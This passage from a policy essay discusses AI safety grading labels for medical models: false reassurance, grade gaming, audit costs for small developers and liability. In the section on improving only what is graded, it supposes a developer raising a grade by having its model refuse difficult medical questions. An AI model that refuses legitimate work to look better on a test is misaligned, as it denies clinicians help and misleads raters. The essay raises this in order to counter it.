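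Johnson and colleagues found some evidence against this worry. People who saw an A estimated, on average, a 43% chance that someone could hack such a device, compared with 63% for a G, the worst grade, so they didn't think an A made it immune. But the researchers didn't ask about an unlabelled device, so the study can't show whether the label made people feel safer than they should. Even people who saw the G gave an average of 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, to the statement that products with the label would protect them from online threats.

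Listing untested hazards would help, provided they are as prominent as the grades. The Heron 2 label lists clinical accuracy as untested, but a manager could easily miss this in a long table. The rater should also show the label to purchasing staff before launch and ask them whether the model is safe to use for prescribing. If many say yes, the design has failed, even if the label is accurate.

### Improving only what the label grades

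A grade can draw attention away from what it leaves out. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards for heart surgery made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A developer could similarly improve a grade for false statements by having its model refuse difficult medical questions. It could also move staff from an ungraded problem, such as flattery, to a graded one.

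Scoring needless refusals would deal with the first problem. For the second, the rater could test one extra, unannounced hazard at each rating, so that neglecting ungraded hazards would be risky. This would cost more, and the developer could reasonably object if the rater had no established test for the extra hazard.

Grading can also distort the raters' work. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. It concluded that New York's inspectors varied so much that the city's grades were unreliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. An AI rater could spend weeks arguing with a developer over a B or a C while a dangerous model went untested. A scheme can limit this by publishing a range of grades when the evidence is unclear and charging developers for retests.

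### The burden on small developers

At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, four AAL-1 audits a year would take up 12% to 24% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 million, but less than 0.03% for one that earns $10 billion. The label could therefore protect the largest developers from competition if hospitals refused to buy unrated models. Without such pressure from buyers, small developers would have little reason to pay for a label. RAND Europe lists weak incentives to join as a challenge for voluntary schemes in general.

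Most developers of frontier models are large, so the problem would mainly affect companies that adapt other people's models. Cheap automated reruns of the standard tests would suit many of them. The scheme could also base its levy on revenue. It shouldn't give small companies easier grades, because a model that recommends the wrong drug dose does as much harm whoever trained it.

Several competing labels would multiply the cost of ratings. A common scale would let a small developer pay for one rating and use it with every customer. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, one participant wanted a central system so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Other participants doubted that ordinary users would want the technical measurements.

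### A grade as a defence against liability

If a letter harms a patient, the hospital may argue that it acted responsibly because the model had a B. Having that defense could weaken its incentive to check letters, especially if the law protected certified companies from lawsuits, as Ball proposes for developers.

The law can treat a grade as evidence without making it a complete defence. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which is only a proposal, complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. If a defective model caused harm, the developer and a hospital that deployed it could each have to pay the full damages, provided their own conduct was a proximate cause. The court would divide the cost between them, partly according to how much information each had about the model's behaviour and risks. California's SB 813 similarly treats an audit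 as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Under such rules, a label could help or hurt the hospital. A current B for prompt injection would support its decision to let the model read referral letters. But if the model invented a dose, the patient's lawyer could point to the C for false statements and to the label's note that nobody had tested clinical accuracy. The hospital could defend itself much better with its own trial results and evidence that a doctor had checked the letter.
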